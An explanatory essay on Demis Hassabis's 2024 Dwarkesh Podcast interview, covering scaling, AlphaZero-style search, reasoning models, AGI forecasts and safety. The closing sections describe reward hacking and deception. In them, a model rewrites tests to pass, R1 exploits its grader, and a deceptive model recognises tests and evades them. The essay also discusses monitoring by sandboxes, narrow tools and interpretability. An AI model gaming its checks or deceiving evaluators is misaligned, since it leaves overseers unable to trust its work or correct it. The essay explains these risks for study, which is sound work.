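# Demis Hassabis on the Dwarkesh Podcast (February 2024): scaling, search and AGI governance

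## The interview and the ideas it assumes

On 28 February 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation with Demis Hassabis, a British AI researcher who was then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. They talked for about an hour, mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Patel asked what kind of system might reach AGI and how soon, how its makers could control it, and who should oversee them. Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI, and by 2024 he ran one of the few laboratories with enough money and computers to try.

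Patel lists the episode in his archive at one hour, one minute and 33 seconds. The transcript, *Demis Hassabis*, groups his questions under nine headings, from the nature of intelligence to the inside of Google DeepMind. Patel, then 23, had started the podcast in 2020 as a computer science student in Texas, and his questions show that he already followed the field closely. He had also interviewed Shane Legg, one of Hassabis's co-founders, and asked Hassabis some of the same questions. Patel later collected interviews with Hassabis and others in a book, *The Scaling Era*.

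The interview's timing affects how to read Hassabis's answers. OpenAI, a San Francisco company backed by Microsoft, had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google was trying to catch up. On 20 April 2023, Google merged DeepMind, which it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, its other well-known AI research team, and put Hassabis in charge of both. Alba and Love (2023) reported the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. In his note to staff that day, which Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis recalled that in 2010 many people had thought of general AI as science fiction.

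Gemini, the new group's first large family of AI models, followed on 6 December. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in the launch post (Pichai and Hassabis, *Introducing Gemini*, 2023) that the shift to AI would be the most profound of our lifetimes. The largest version, Gemini Ultra, set new best results on 30 of the 32 benchmarks Google reported. Hassabis told Patel that Gemini was the first result of the merger and that its name, which suggests twins, referred to the merger. Patel said more than once that Google now had the best models in the world, and Hassabis did not correct him. So Hassabis spoke from a position of some confidence, about three months after a successful launch and in the middle of an AI race.

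### Hassabis before and after the interview

Hassabis grew up in north London and reached master standard at chess when he was 13. At 17 he co-designed *Theme Park*, a simulation game that sold several million copies, and led its programming. He studied computer science at Cambridge, ran his own games studio until 2005, and finished a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London in 2009.

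Hassabis's first academic paper was about patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain on which memory depends. Doctors already knew that such damage causes amnesia. Hassabis and his colleagues showed that these patients also could not imagine themselves in new experiences. He told Patel he had concluded that the brain rebuilds a past scene from familiar components rather than replaying it like a videotape. Imagination may combine the same components in new ways, for a purpose such as planning. He thought that AI systems in 2024 probably still lacked this ability, and much of what he proposed for them amounts to supplying it.

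Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Its best-known scientific result is AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work, some months after the interview.

Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. On 5 August 2026, Google announced in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that he would become the laboratory's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. He also remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

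The press described more troubled circumstances around the move. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its June target, and that Google had lost Jumper to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, to OpenAI. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delays had to do with Hassabis's decision. According to Nolan, Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. When Hassabis said in 2024 what "we" would do if a model behaved alarmingly in training, he spoke as the executive in charge of that training, a job Kavukcuoglu has held since August 2026.

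### The bet on learning

Hassabis's view of how to reach AGI goes back to a technical choice he and his co-founders made in 2010. They were reacting against expert systems, programs in which engineers write specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. A medical expert system might contain the rule that a patient with a fever and a stiff neck needs a test for meningitis, along with thousands of others. It can handle only the cases somebody foresaw, and a wrong rule stays wrong until somebody rewrites it. Hassabis told Patel that the founders thought AI projects of the 1990s, at places like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had failed this way, because the masses of handcrafted information "turned out to be wrong or too rigid." The founders looked instead for methods that would apply to almost anything, improve with more computing power, and need little hand-coded knowledge. They settled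 on deep learning, reinforcement learning and search.

Deep learning uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations arranged in layers. A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that set how strongly each calculation affects the next. Training starts with more or less random weights. A program measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes rules for the network to follow at any stage. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone with a copy can run it and alter it. This is why Patel and Hassabis spent several minutes discussing how to stop people from stealing the weights.

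In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a number called the reward, rather than being given a desired output to copy. Training adjusts it towards the actions that earn more reward. DeepMind's first big success combined this with deep learning. In December 2013 the company announced the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from only the pixels on the screen and played some of them better than people do. For each available joystick move, the network estimated how many points the move would bring in the long run. After a move, training pushed that estimate towards the points just scored plus the network's highest estimate for any move on the next screen. Over many games, the estimates for early moves came to include points that those moves made possible much later.

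Search means exploring possible sequences of steps and comparing where they lead before choosing one. A chess program considers a move, the replies to it, the answers to those replies, and so on. The possibilities multiply quickly. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking just four moves ahead (two by each side) gives 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. A search program therefore needs a good way to select which branches to explore. It also needs a way to work out what each step would lead to. In chess, the rules determine this. Outside games there are usually no such rules, so the system has to rely on a world model, an internal means of predicting what will follow from a situation or an action. Hassabis used this term throughout the interview. It connects his neuroscience to his engineering, because a person who imagines the result of an action before taking it is also using a model of the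 world.

Hassabis told Patel that games suited this programme because research in them is efficient and the reward is extremely easy to specify, since most games already have a score or a winner. He acknowledged that real-world goals can be much harder to define, because they must be general enough to be useful and specific enough to point the system in the right direction. He thought science was easier than most real-world cases, since a scientific problem usually comes with some way to specify the goal. The games programme reached its high point in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go, by four games to one. Hassabis believes the match persuaded many other researchers that such systems were ready to scale.

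This is a founder's account of his own foresight, and it makes the founders look rather good, but some of his other answers complicate it. The systems that set off the race of 2023 were language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and now often handle images, audio and video too. They rest on the transformer, a network design from Google Research and Google Brain. Hassabis credited his colleagues there for it and called DeepMind's own early work along the same lines less elegant. He also said that five or more years earlier he would have guessed that AI needed another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps something closer to the brain, before it could form abstract concepts. Language models seemed to him to have picked up such concepts implicitly from more text and more computing power. He said that if the public had not taken to chatbots, the field would have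 produced more specialised systems like AlphaFold and AlphaGo first. The bet on general learning methods looks very good in hindsight, but it is less clear that games were the main route to progress.

As evidence in the founders' favour, Patel said that Legg's 2009 doctoral thesis had proposed testing for AI by asking whether a system could compress Wikipedia. Compressing text is nearly the same task as the one chatbots perform, predicting the next word. If a model gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, a well-designed code can store that word in about log₂(1/*p*) bits. A word given a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word given 1/1,024 takes ten, so better predictions produce a smaller file. Engineers train language models to reduce the average of log₂(1/*p*) over a huge body of text.

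The success of that training led to the scaling hypothesis, the claim that enough computing power and varied data are sufficient to produce general intelligence. Patel put the strong version to Hassabis more bluntly: "you just throw enough compute at a wide enough distribution of data." DeepMind's founders had some sympathy with the idea from the start. Hassabis recalled that Legg always thought in terms of curves of computing power and compared them loosely with the number of neurons and synapses in the brain. But DeepMind had picked reinforcement learning and search as two of its three methods, so it was never likely to conclude that prediction alone was enough. After the merger, Hassabis oversaw both Brain's work on transformers and DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, and in the interview he proposed combining them.

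### Caution as a method

Hassabis called himself "a huge techno-optimist" but wanted people to be cautious because nobody knows much about the systems that are coming. He thought the only sensible response to that much uncertainty was cautious optimism combined with the scientific method, which meant understanding as much as possible about what a system can do, and what would follow from it, before it happens. He contrasted this with A/B testing, the software industry's practice of giving different versions of a product to different groups of users and watching what they do. He did not want such tests run live on the world with systems this consequential, because the unintended consequences may be quite severe. He wanted the field to drop the attitude of "move fast and break things," an old Facebook motto, though he acknowledged that it had perhaps served Silicon Valley well in the past and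 had produced important innovations.

Some of this language was Google's, which is a reason to take it less seriously. Hassabis described "bold and responsible" as a kind of company mantra, and Pichai had used almost the same words at Gemini's launch. Fortune (2023) quoted Pichai's line and noted that the release would probably intensify the competition with OpenAI and Microsoft. But Hassabis's concern predates the race. He told Patel that he and Legg had thought about the dangers since before they started DeepMind, because they had planned for success. In 2023 he also signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which few heads of large technology businesses say about their own product.

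Hassabis also praised the chance to ship new work immediately into Google products with billions of users, and he argued that real-world use "battle tests" a laboratory's ideas. Researchers who stay in a bunker, he said, can end up improving internal scores that no longer reflect anything people care about. This is an argument for learning from the public, but a few minutes later he warned against roughly that. One can reconcile the two through his remark that the systems of early 2024 were not dangerous, in his opinion, but might become so in a few years. On that reading, a company may learn from its users while mistakes do little harm but has to test in private once they could do more. The weakness of this reading is that Hassabis did not say when the switch should happen, and he admitted that he would need to understand the systems much better before he could list what a developer should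 check.

Hassabis came back to the subject in his last answer. He said ChatGPT's popularity had surprised him and had brought in so much venture capital and noise that everyone was "almost losing their minds." He hoped the careful approach would not get lost in the rush.

### What Hassabis claimed

Hassabis told Patel that larger and more accurate models are necessary for AGI but probably not enough. He said they will also need planning and search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. He gave no date, but said he would not be surprised to see AGI-like systems within the next decade. He thought such systems could be quite good at helping to design their successors.

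Hassabis said that researchers lacked good enough tests for dangerous behaviour, especially deception, and should develop them before powerful systems arrive. He wanted developers to experiment inside sealed simulations, guard the weights against theft, and ideally pause and investigate if a model did something it had been told not to do and then lied about it. He considered the technology too consequential for any one company, or even one industry, to control. He said governments, universities and civil society should all help decide how it is used, and he wanted an international consensus and, if possible, discussion at the United Nations level.

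## Adding search to a scaled-up language model

Hassabis told Patel he was betting on both scale and new methods, which he called "a loose betting." He said roughly half of Google DeepMind's effort went into scaling and half into inventing the next architectures and algorithms. He thought nobody knew whether scaling would hit a wall, and he wanted to push it as hard as possible to find out.

### What scaling buys

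Researchers estimate the benefit of a larger training run with a scaling law, a curve fitted to smaller runs. A simple one is

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−b)

Here C is the computing power used in training and L is the model's error at predicting text. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constants a and b come from the fit. The second term, the reducible error, shrinks slowly as computing power grows. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts it by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times the computing power.

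Users care about abilities, such as solving mathematics problems, and these can improve much more or much less than the error does. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model must get every one right. If its reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of solving the problem rises from 12% to 36%. But an ability can also fail to improve when the error falls. Patel pointed out that OpenAI had predicted the training error of its GPT-4 model from far smaller models. Hassabis agreed that this often works, but said that the improvement sometimes does not carry over to mathematics or to MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A laboratory can therefore predict a model's error quite precisely and still be unsure what the model will be able to do.

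Patel also asked why Google had not made Gemini ten times bigger. Hassabis answered that only so much computing power fits in one data centre, and that engineers have to adjust the training settings at each new size. Predictions across several orders of magnitude sometimes fail, so engineers need data points in between. He said one would want to scale up by about tenfold at most between generations. At that rate, halving the reducible error on the curve above would take six generations.

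The two halves of his effort also compete for the same computers. Hassabis said that a new idea is useful only if it works at scale, and that some of the most valuable ideas work only in large experiments. Testing them takes a lot of computing power.

### How AlphaZero searches

Hassabis wanted to add something like the search in AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. A neural network takes in a board position and gives each move a probability, which is higher for more promising moves. It also estimates the game's result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.

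The program uses the network to build a tree of possible continuations. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N/(1+n)

until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. Q is the average value of the positions the search has so far found beyond that move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N counts how often the search has passed through the position, and n counts how often it chose this move there. The factor c controls how much the program explores, and it grows as the search goes on, as *Chess AI* (2021) explains. The network then evaluates the new position, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led to it.

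Suppose c is 1 and the search has passed through a position 100 times. It has tried one move 80 times, with a P of 0.6 and a Q of 0.10, so that move scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.17. It has tried another move only three times, with a P of 0.1 and a Q of 0.05, so that move scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/4, or 0.30. The search tries the second move next, although the network rated it lower and its results so far are worse. If its results stay poor, the bonus shrinks as n rises, and the search rarely tries it.

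During training, AlphaZero made 800 such passes before each move, then favoured the moves it had explored most. After each game, training pushed the network's estimates of the result towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards how often the search had tried each move. The second adjustment improves the network's choice of moves because the search looks ahead, and so usually chooses better than the network would alone. The network learns to guess immediately what took 800 passes to find, and later searches start from those better guesses. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games.

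Patel worried about how much computation this would take with language models. He said, mistakenly, that even AlphaGo had needed to run a large language model on each node of the tree. AlphaGo's networks were convolutional, a design suited to images and grids, and they read the board rather than text. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo first learned from databases of human games, and only its successor, AlphaGo Zero, relied on self-play. Patel's worry is still sound, because this kind of search runs a network on every new position and language models are usually much bigger than AlphaGo's networks.

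### Whether a better model needs less search

Hassabis's main answer to the amount of computation search requires was that a better world model makes search more efficient. A network that could narrow every choice from 30 moves to three would cut the 810,000 sequences in the earlier chess example to 3⁴, or 81. But the network might discard the best move. If it keeps the best move 95% of the time at each choice, it keeps all four best moves only about 81% of the time. AlphaZero's formula reduces this risk because its bonus for a neglected move keeps growing.

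In the 100-game chess match that Silver and colleagues reported, AlphaZero did not lose a game to Stockfish, though it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) gave fuller results in *AlphaZero*, with speeds of 60,000 and roughly 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six.

Hassabis told Patel that AlphaZero looks at tens of thousands of positions per decision, traditional programs at millions, and a human champion at a few hundred. He made a similar comparison to reporters when DeepMind published AlphaZero, though VentureBeat quoted him as putting a grandmaster at about 100. These figures are loose. In the 2017 match each program had a minute per move, enough for AlphaZero to examine 4.8 million positions at its published speed. Tens of thousands is closer to what it examined in one second. The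 ratio of about a thousand to one between traditional programs and AlphaZero is reliable, but it compares positions, not computation. AlphaZero ran a deep network for each evaluation, while Stockfish used a handcrafted formula that took much less computation.

AlphaProof provides a cleaner test because it allows one system to be compared with itself as its network improves. Google DeepMind (2024) announced this mathematical system five months after the interview, and Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) published the details in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. They saved versions of AlphaProof at different stages of training and tested each with increasing amounts of search on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The final version solved about 30% of the problems with only 300 search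 steps. Earlier versions could not match that even with vastly more search. This strongly supports Hassabis's claim, although the training that made the searches so efficient took a great deal of computation.

### Language models with search

Hassabis's own laboratory ran the most literal test of his proposal. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.7 billion weights, based on Gemini's design, on text records of chess and three other board games. The model learned to track the board, list the legal moves and estimate each move's chance of winning. The researchers then added an AlphaZero-style search, which used the language model as its world model because no chess program supplied the rules.

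Chess players measure strength in Elo points. Without search, the model's estimated rating was 2923. With 100 simulated continuations per move it was 2988, and with 2,000 it was 3209. That total gain of 286 points means the model with the most search should score about 84% against the version without search. The exact ratings are doubtful because the researchers tied them to ratings from fast chess, and the searching model was too slow to play at that speed. But each increase in search raised the rating, and more search also improved play in the other games.

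Schultz and colleagues also tried to do without the separate search program. They trained the model on search trees written out as text, so that it would produce such a tree in a single answer before choosing a move. Larger trees again produced stronger play. In one position the model's first choice was a weak queen move, but it found the only winning move after writing out the replies.

So the combination works, at least in a favourable setting. The model learned from chess evaluations supplied by Stockfish, which at full strength was still well ahead, with a rating of 3474. The model had seen only game data and could not hold a conversation. The researchers left open how to design a good value estimate for general conversation, which a general assistant would need most.

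### Reasoning models

AI companies soon found a way to improve reasoning without an explicit search tree. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek explained how it had built one.

DeepSeek started from a large language model and had it write 16 attempts at each of a set of problems with checkable answers. A simple program rewarded correct answers and the required format, and training made the better attempts more likely. Each attempt was weighted by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so a rare success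 has a large effect on training.

Nobody showed this first version, R1-Zero, how to reason. During training its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work, go back and try other approaches. Its score on AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek also tried AlphaZero-style tree search, but could not use it to keep improving the model. A chess position offers a few dozen moves, but text can continue in exponentially more ways. When the researchers limited the number of branches, the search could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied at every step on a network that judged whether a partial answer was going well, and they struggled to train that network. *DeepSeek-R1* says these results do not mean that tree search cannot produce good reasoning models, which is fair, since one team's early failure does not prove much. Later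 in 2025, *DeepSearch* put tree search back into this kind of training.

Sampling many answers, a looser form of search, still helped the finished model, R1. It solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on a single try, and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common answer from many tries. At least one of 64 tries was correct on 90% of the problems. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that did not reason at length, taking the most common answer from 64 tries raised the score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The extra tries added more points for the stronger model, much as Hassabis had argued about search.

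How much of Hassabis's prediction came true depends on what counts as search. He had described an AlphaZero-like planner on top of the model, and also chaining lines of reasoning together to explore many possibilities. R1 has no separate planner, but it does explore alternatives and abandon bad ones in the text it generates. He seems to have been right about the missing ability but less right about the mechanism. In January 2025, after the first reasoning models appeared, he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AI still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. AI companies keep many details of their best models secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much explicit search those models use alongside learned reasoning.

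### Rewards without a winner

Patel objected that, unlike a game of Go, a language model's train of thought has no clear winner, and he asked how training would determine which thoughts to reward. Hassabis fell back on his view that science, at least, usually allows a clear goal.

Mathematics gives his reply its strongest support. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Its three-billion-weight network suggests the next step and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a tree search uses both. The reward is −1 for each step, so shorter proofs get a higher total reward. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its problems, and experts first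 had to translate them into Lean by hand.

More search helped, but the gains were limited. On a large set of past Olympiad problems, Hubert and colleagues reported that AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of search per problem on one chip, and 43.7% with 12 hours. To solve more, the system generated many variants of a hard problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those before trying the original again. This raised the score to 58.3% but took 500 chip-days per problem.

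Hassabis was very optimistic about synthetic data, which AI systems produce through simulation or by playing or conversing with each other. Patel asked how such data could contain anything the model did not already know. Hassabis said that this needed a whole science, and suggested finding gaps in the training data and filling them. AlphaProof suggests a more specific answer. A Gemini-based model turned about one million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million Lean problems, many of them presumably imperfect translations. The imperfect translations did little harm, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove any valid statement and Lean would check the result. The new information came from Lean's checks, just as in chess it comes from the rules that determine who won. Two chatbots in conversation have no comparable check unless somebody supplies one.

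Patel's objection therefore still applies outside mathematics and programming. DeepSeek did not use neural networks to grade R1's reasoning, because a model in training tends to find answers that fool the grader. No simple rule could grade general helpfulness, so DeepSeek trained a network to imitate preferences between answers. It used those rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead the model to exploit the grader. Hassabis's reply covered science, but a general assistant also has to write letters and give advice.

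Even in science, Hassabis thought a clear goal was easier to find than the right question. He told Patel that asking the right question is the hardest part, and that AI systems could not really do it. A year later he told Kantrowitz that a sharper test was whether a system that can play Go at world-champion level could also invent the game.

In 2026 AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of conjectures that had been open for decades. This is strong evidence for Hassabis's view that AI can do a lot once somebody has stated the goal. It is weaker evidence about AI's ability to ask questions, because mathematicians had posed those conjectures. Solving problems and posing them overlap, though, since a long proof requires its author to invent useful intermediate questions. AlphaProof did this in a small way when it made variants of a problem. Hubert and colleagues still considered it an unsolved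 problem to have AI build new theories and judge which mathematics is interesting.

### Scaling alone, or experience alone

Some researchers think that adding search, as Hassabis proposes, is unnecessary because scaling will be enough. To predict the next line of a textbook very well, a model must in effect work out the answer, so good enough prediction should require reasoning. People who bet on scale have also tended to be right. Hassabis was surprised by the concepts that large models had formed, and he told Patel that they had also learned more about the physical world from language alone than he had expected.

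The results from R1 make it hard to believe that prediction alone is the practical route. Reinforcement learning took the same starting model from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, while on the scaling curve, ten times the computing power cuts reducible error by 11%. But the method worked only on larger models. When DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, they did not improve meaningfully. A defender of scaling can also reply that reinforcement learning is just another way to use computing power, with little human design in it. If that counts as scaling, the defender and Hassabis disagree on quite little.

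The opposite view is that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made this case in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people already know, and that useful human data is running out. They wanted agents that act in the world over long periods and learn from measurable results, such as a user's health or exam scores. Agents would then learn from the consequences of an answer instead of human judgments of it, which might also answer Patel's objection. Learning this way would be slow where consequences take years to appear, and people would still have to choose which measurements matter.

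Hassabis told Patel that he saw no theoretical reason why a system could not build all its knowledge from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and that some of his colleagues were working on it. But he thought it made no sense to ignore everything people had already written down. Systems built since then mostly support his view. AlphaProof began with about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics and roughly 300,000 steps from human proofs. R1-Zero learned to reason without human demonstrations, but it started from a model trained on human text.

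Unlike R1-Zero, the finished R1 was trained on human-like examples of reasoning and a wider range of tasks. DeepSeek's comparison of the two suggests that this extra training did more to make the model usable than to improve its mathematics. R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on a Chinese mathematics contest (88.1% against 78.8%) and slightly lower on AIME. But it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it scored only 46.6% on a test of following instructions, against R1's 83.3%.

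## AGI timelines, self-improvement and when to stop training

Patel asked Hassabis for a date for AGI, mentioning that Shane Legg had said 2028. Hassabis declined to give one because there were too many unknowns and human ingenuity keeps producing surprises. But he said that DeepMind's founders had thought of AGI in 2010 as a 20-year project and that they were on track. He "wouldn't be surprised if we had AGI-like systems within the next decade."

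That answer contains two dates, 2030 (twenty years from 2010) and early 2034 (a decade from the interview). Hassabis's saying he wouldn't be surprised is also a weak claim, since someone could say that with a probability of 30% or 90% in mind. Legg's date was imprecise too, at least as Patel quoted it, because Patel called 2028 Legg's modal outcome and then said it was maybe his median. The mode is the most likely year, while the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. If a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as AGI forecasts often do, the median is usually later than the mode.

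### How the forecast moved

Hassabis had sounded bolder in May 2023, when Fortune (2023) quoted him as expecting "very capable, very general systems in the next few years," though that phrase could describe the language models Google has sold since.

Hassabis's estimate hardly changed in the two years after the interview. In May 2025 an interviewer asked him and Google co-founder Sergey Brin whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said just before and Hassabis said just after, according to Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025). Two months later Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the chance of AGI by 2030 was about 50% (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). In May 2026 he still expected AGI around 2030 but thought 2029 was possible, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). At Stanford that month, he said 2030 plus or minus a year (McDowell, 2026).

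The larger change came in October 2026, when he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that he expected AGI in two to three years, or between October 2028 and October 2029. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The magazine gave his forecast from earlier in the year as three to five years. Kanchwala noted that other outlets had reported different figures, but counted from May, three to five years roughly matches the range of 2029 to 2031. The middle of his range moved earlier by a little over a year, to about April 2029. His forecast is now close to the date that Patel attributed to Legg.

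A forecast like this also depends on what counts as AGI. Hassabis did not define it for Patel, and "AGI-like" is vague. He told Fridman in 2025 that his bar was high. The system would have to match all the brain's cognitive functions, without the mix of brilliance and obvious flaws seen in today's systems, and it would have to be truly inventive. He suggested testing it on tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then giving a few hundred leading experts a month or two to find an obvious flaw. He would also look for feats of invention, such as coming up with special and general relativity when given everything people had written up to 1900.

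His general definition was the same in October 2026, but the relativity test had become easier. The version Kanchwala described, which Hassabis calls the Einstein Test, has a cut-off of 1911 and requires only general relativity. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, the starting point for general relativity. The easier test probably explains little of the change in his forecast, since it was only one sign among several. The test would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, and a system might fail for lack of data.

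### AI that speeds up AI research

Patel then asked whether an AGI would speed up AI research, perhaps over months and years rather than overnight. Better AI would do better research, which would produce still better AI. The fast version of this loop is called an intelligence explosion.

Whether AI self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation needs the same amount of work, the second takes six months and the third takes three. The total stays under 24 months, however many generations follow. But if each generation needs twice as much work as the last, each still takes 12 months and there is no explosion.

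The self-improvement loop is also weak while AI does only part of the work. If programming takes half the time in a research project and AI makes the programming ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster, because the other half takes as long as before.

Hassabis called the self-improvement loop "potentially possible." He pointed out that language models could already program quite well, and imagined that combining them with theorem-proving systems might produce something quite good at designing future versions of itself. But he said this partly depended on what society decided to use the first such systems for, and that people had to think about the safety implications.

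That condition is hard to accept as stated, because he did not say how society would make such a decision. The companies have more or less made that decision already. In May 2026 Hassabis told Axios that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on self-improvement. He expected it to bring clear gains in research speed as well as risks. He called the work so far "soft self-improvement," meaning coding agents were making engineers much more productive.

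In 2025 Fridman asked Hassabis about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the ones that perform better. Hassabis said it was very good at improving something specific, such as a method for multiplying matrices, while people made various decisions along the way. He said an instruction to make a better version of itself would be too vague for it. He doubted that such a system could have invented the transformer in 2017, and said nobody had a system that had clearly made a leap of that size. He put the odds that AGI needed any new ideas at about 50/50. He was also not sure that a fully automatic self-improvement loop was desirable, since it could lead to a very sudden takeoff.

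Those doubts do not rule out soft self-improvement, in which AI can speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the main ideas, as in the example of the half-automated project. Axios wrote in May 2026 that AI systems were not yet getting better on their own, though the pace of development was clearly accelerating. It is much less certain how soon AI could supply the ideas too.

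### Training on outcomes

Patel worried that the methods that make models more capable could also make them less human. He thought that learning to predict text was a kind of guardrail, because it requires a model to write roughly as a person would. Reinforcement learning weakens this guardrail because it rewards the outcome, not how the model reached it. He added that people would soon be unable to check some of the work. If a model proposes a million lines of changes to a program, no reviewer can tell whether all of them fit what people wanted.

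Suppose a model has to make a faulty program pass its tests. In one attempt it fixes the fault, and in another it rewrites the tests so that the program passes. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, both attempts earn 1, and training makes both more likely.

Developers can keep some of the restraint by subtracting a penalty from the reward r, so that training maximises the average of

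r − β·ln(p/p₀)

Here p is the probability the model now gives its answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave that answer before this stage of training. If an answer has become 1,000 times more likely, the penalty is 6.9β. With β at 0.01, that is about 0.07, far less than a reward of 1. A much larger β keeps the model close to human text, but also prevents it from learning much. The penalty discourages brilliant new proofs as well as rigged tests, since both were unlikely before.

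Hassabis never said whether training on outcomes would make models less human. He first said that a system needs some grounding in reality to achieve its goals at all, and that images, video and simulated worlds would help provide it. This does not settle the question, because a system can understand the world very well and still pursue the wrong goals. Patel replied that he also meant grounding in how people think, and asked what it would take to align a system smarter than a human, meaning to make it reliably pursue what people want. Hassabis then listed several lines of safety research.

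DeepSeek later encountered a version of this problem with R1, which could learn to exploit the network that graded its answers if trained against it for too long. Better grounding in Hassabis's sense would not necessarily prevent this and might make it worse, because a model that understands its grader better may find more ways to exploit it.

### Checking a system that people cannot follow

Hassabis's safety proposals were mostly ways to find out what a system is doing. He wanted better tests of whether a model can deceive people or copy its own code out of the laboratory. Because general systems can behave in so many ways, he expected much of the testing to be automated, perhaps with methods from self-play. He ideally wanted formal proofs of what a system could not do, but he thought those would be hard to get and would settle for "empirical bounds."

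Such bounds are useful but limited. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about one in 1,000, which still allows a million failures in a billion requests. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same in both.

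A deceptive system would violate that second assumption, which is why Hassabis called deception a "root node" trait. If developers are confident that a model reveals what it thinks, they can trust its other test results and use the model to explain itself. Otherwise, good results might only mean that the model recognised the tests.

Hassabis proposed running risky experiments in hardened sandboxes, which are simulations secured to keep the AI in and hackers out. He also suggested using narrow AI tools, specialised for one domain, to analyse and summarise what a more general system was doing. This is his best answer to the problem of checking a million lines of code, since a tool can read them all and point people to the suspicious parts. People then have to trust the tool, but a narrow system is easier to test than a general one.

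Hassabis also wanted researchers to study the concepts and representations inside a network, which he called "virtual brain analytics." He compared this to scanning a brain or recording from single cells, and praised the work of Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field. If people could see which concepts a system was using, its thinking might be less alien to them. In 2024 he did not think the techniques were sophisticated enough even to locate the part of a network where practice at coding had improved its use of language.

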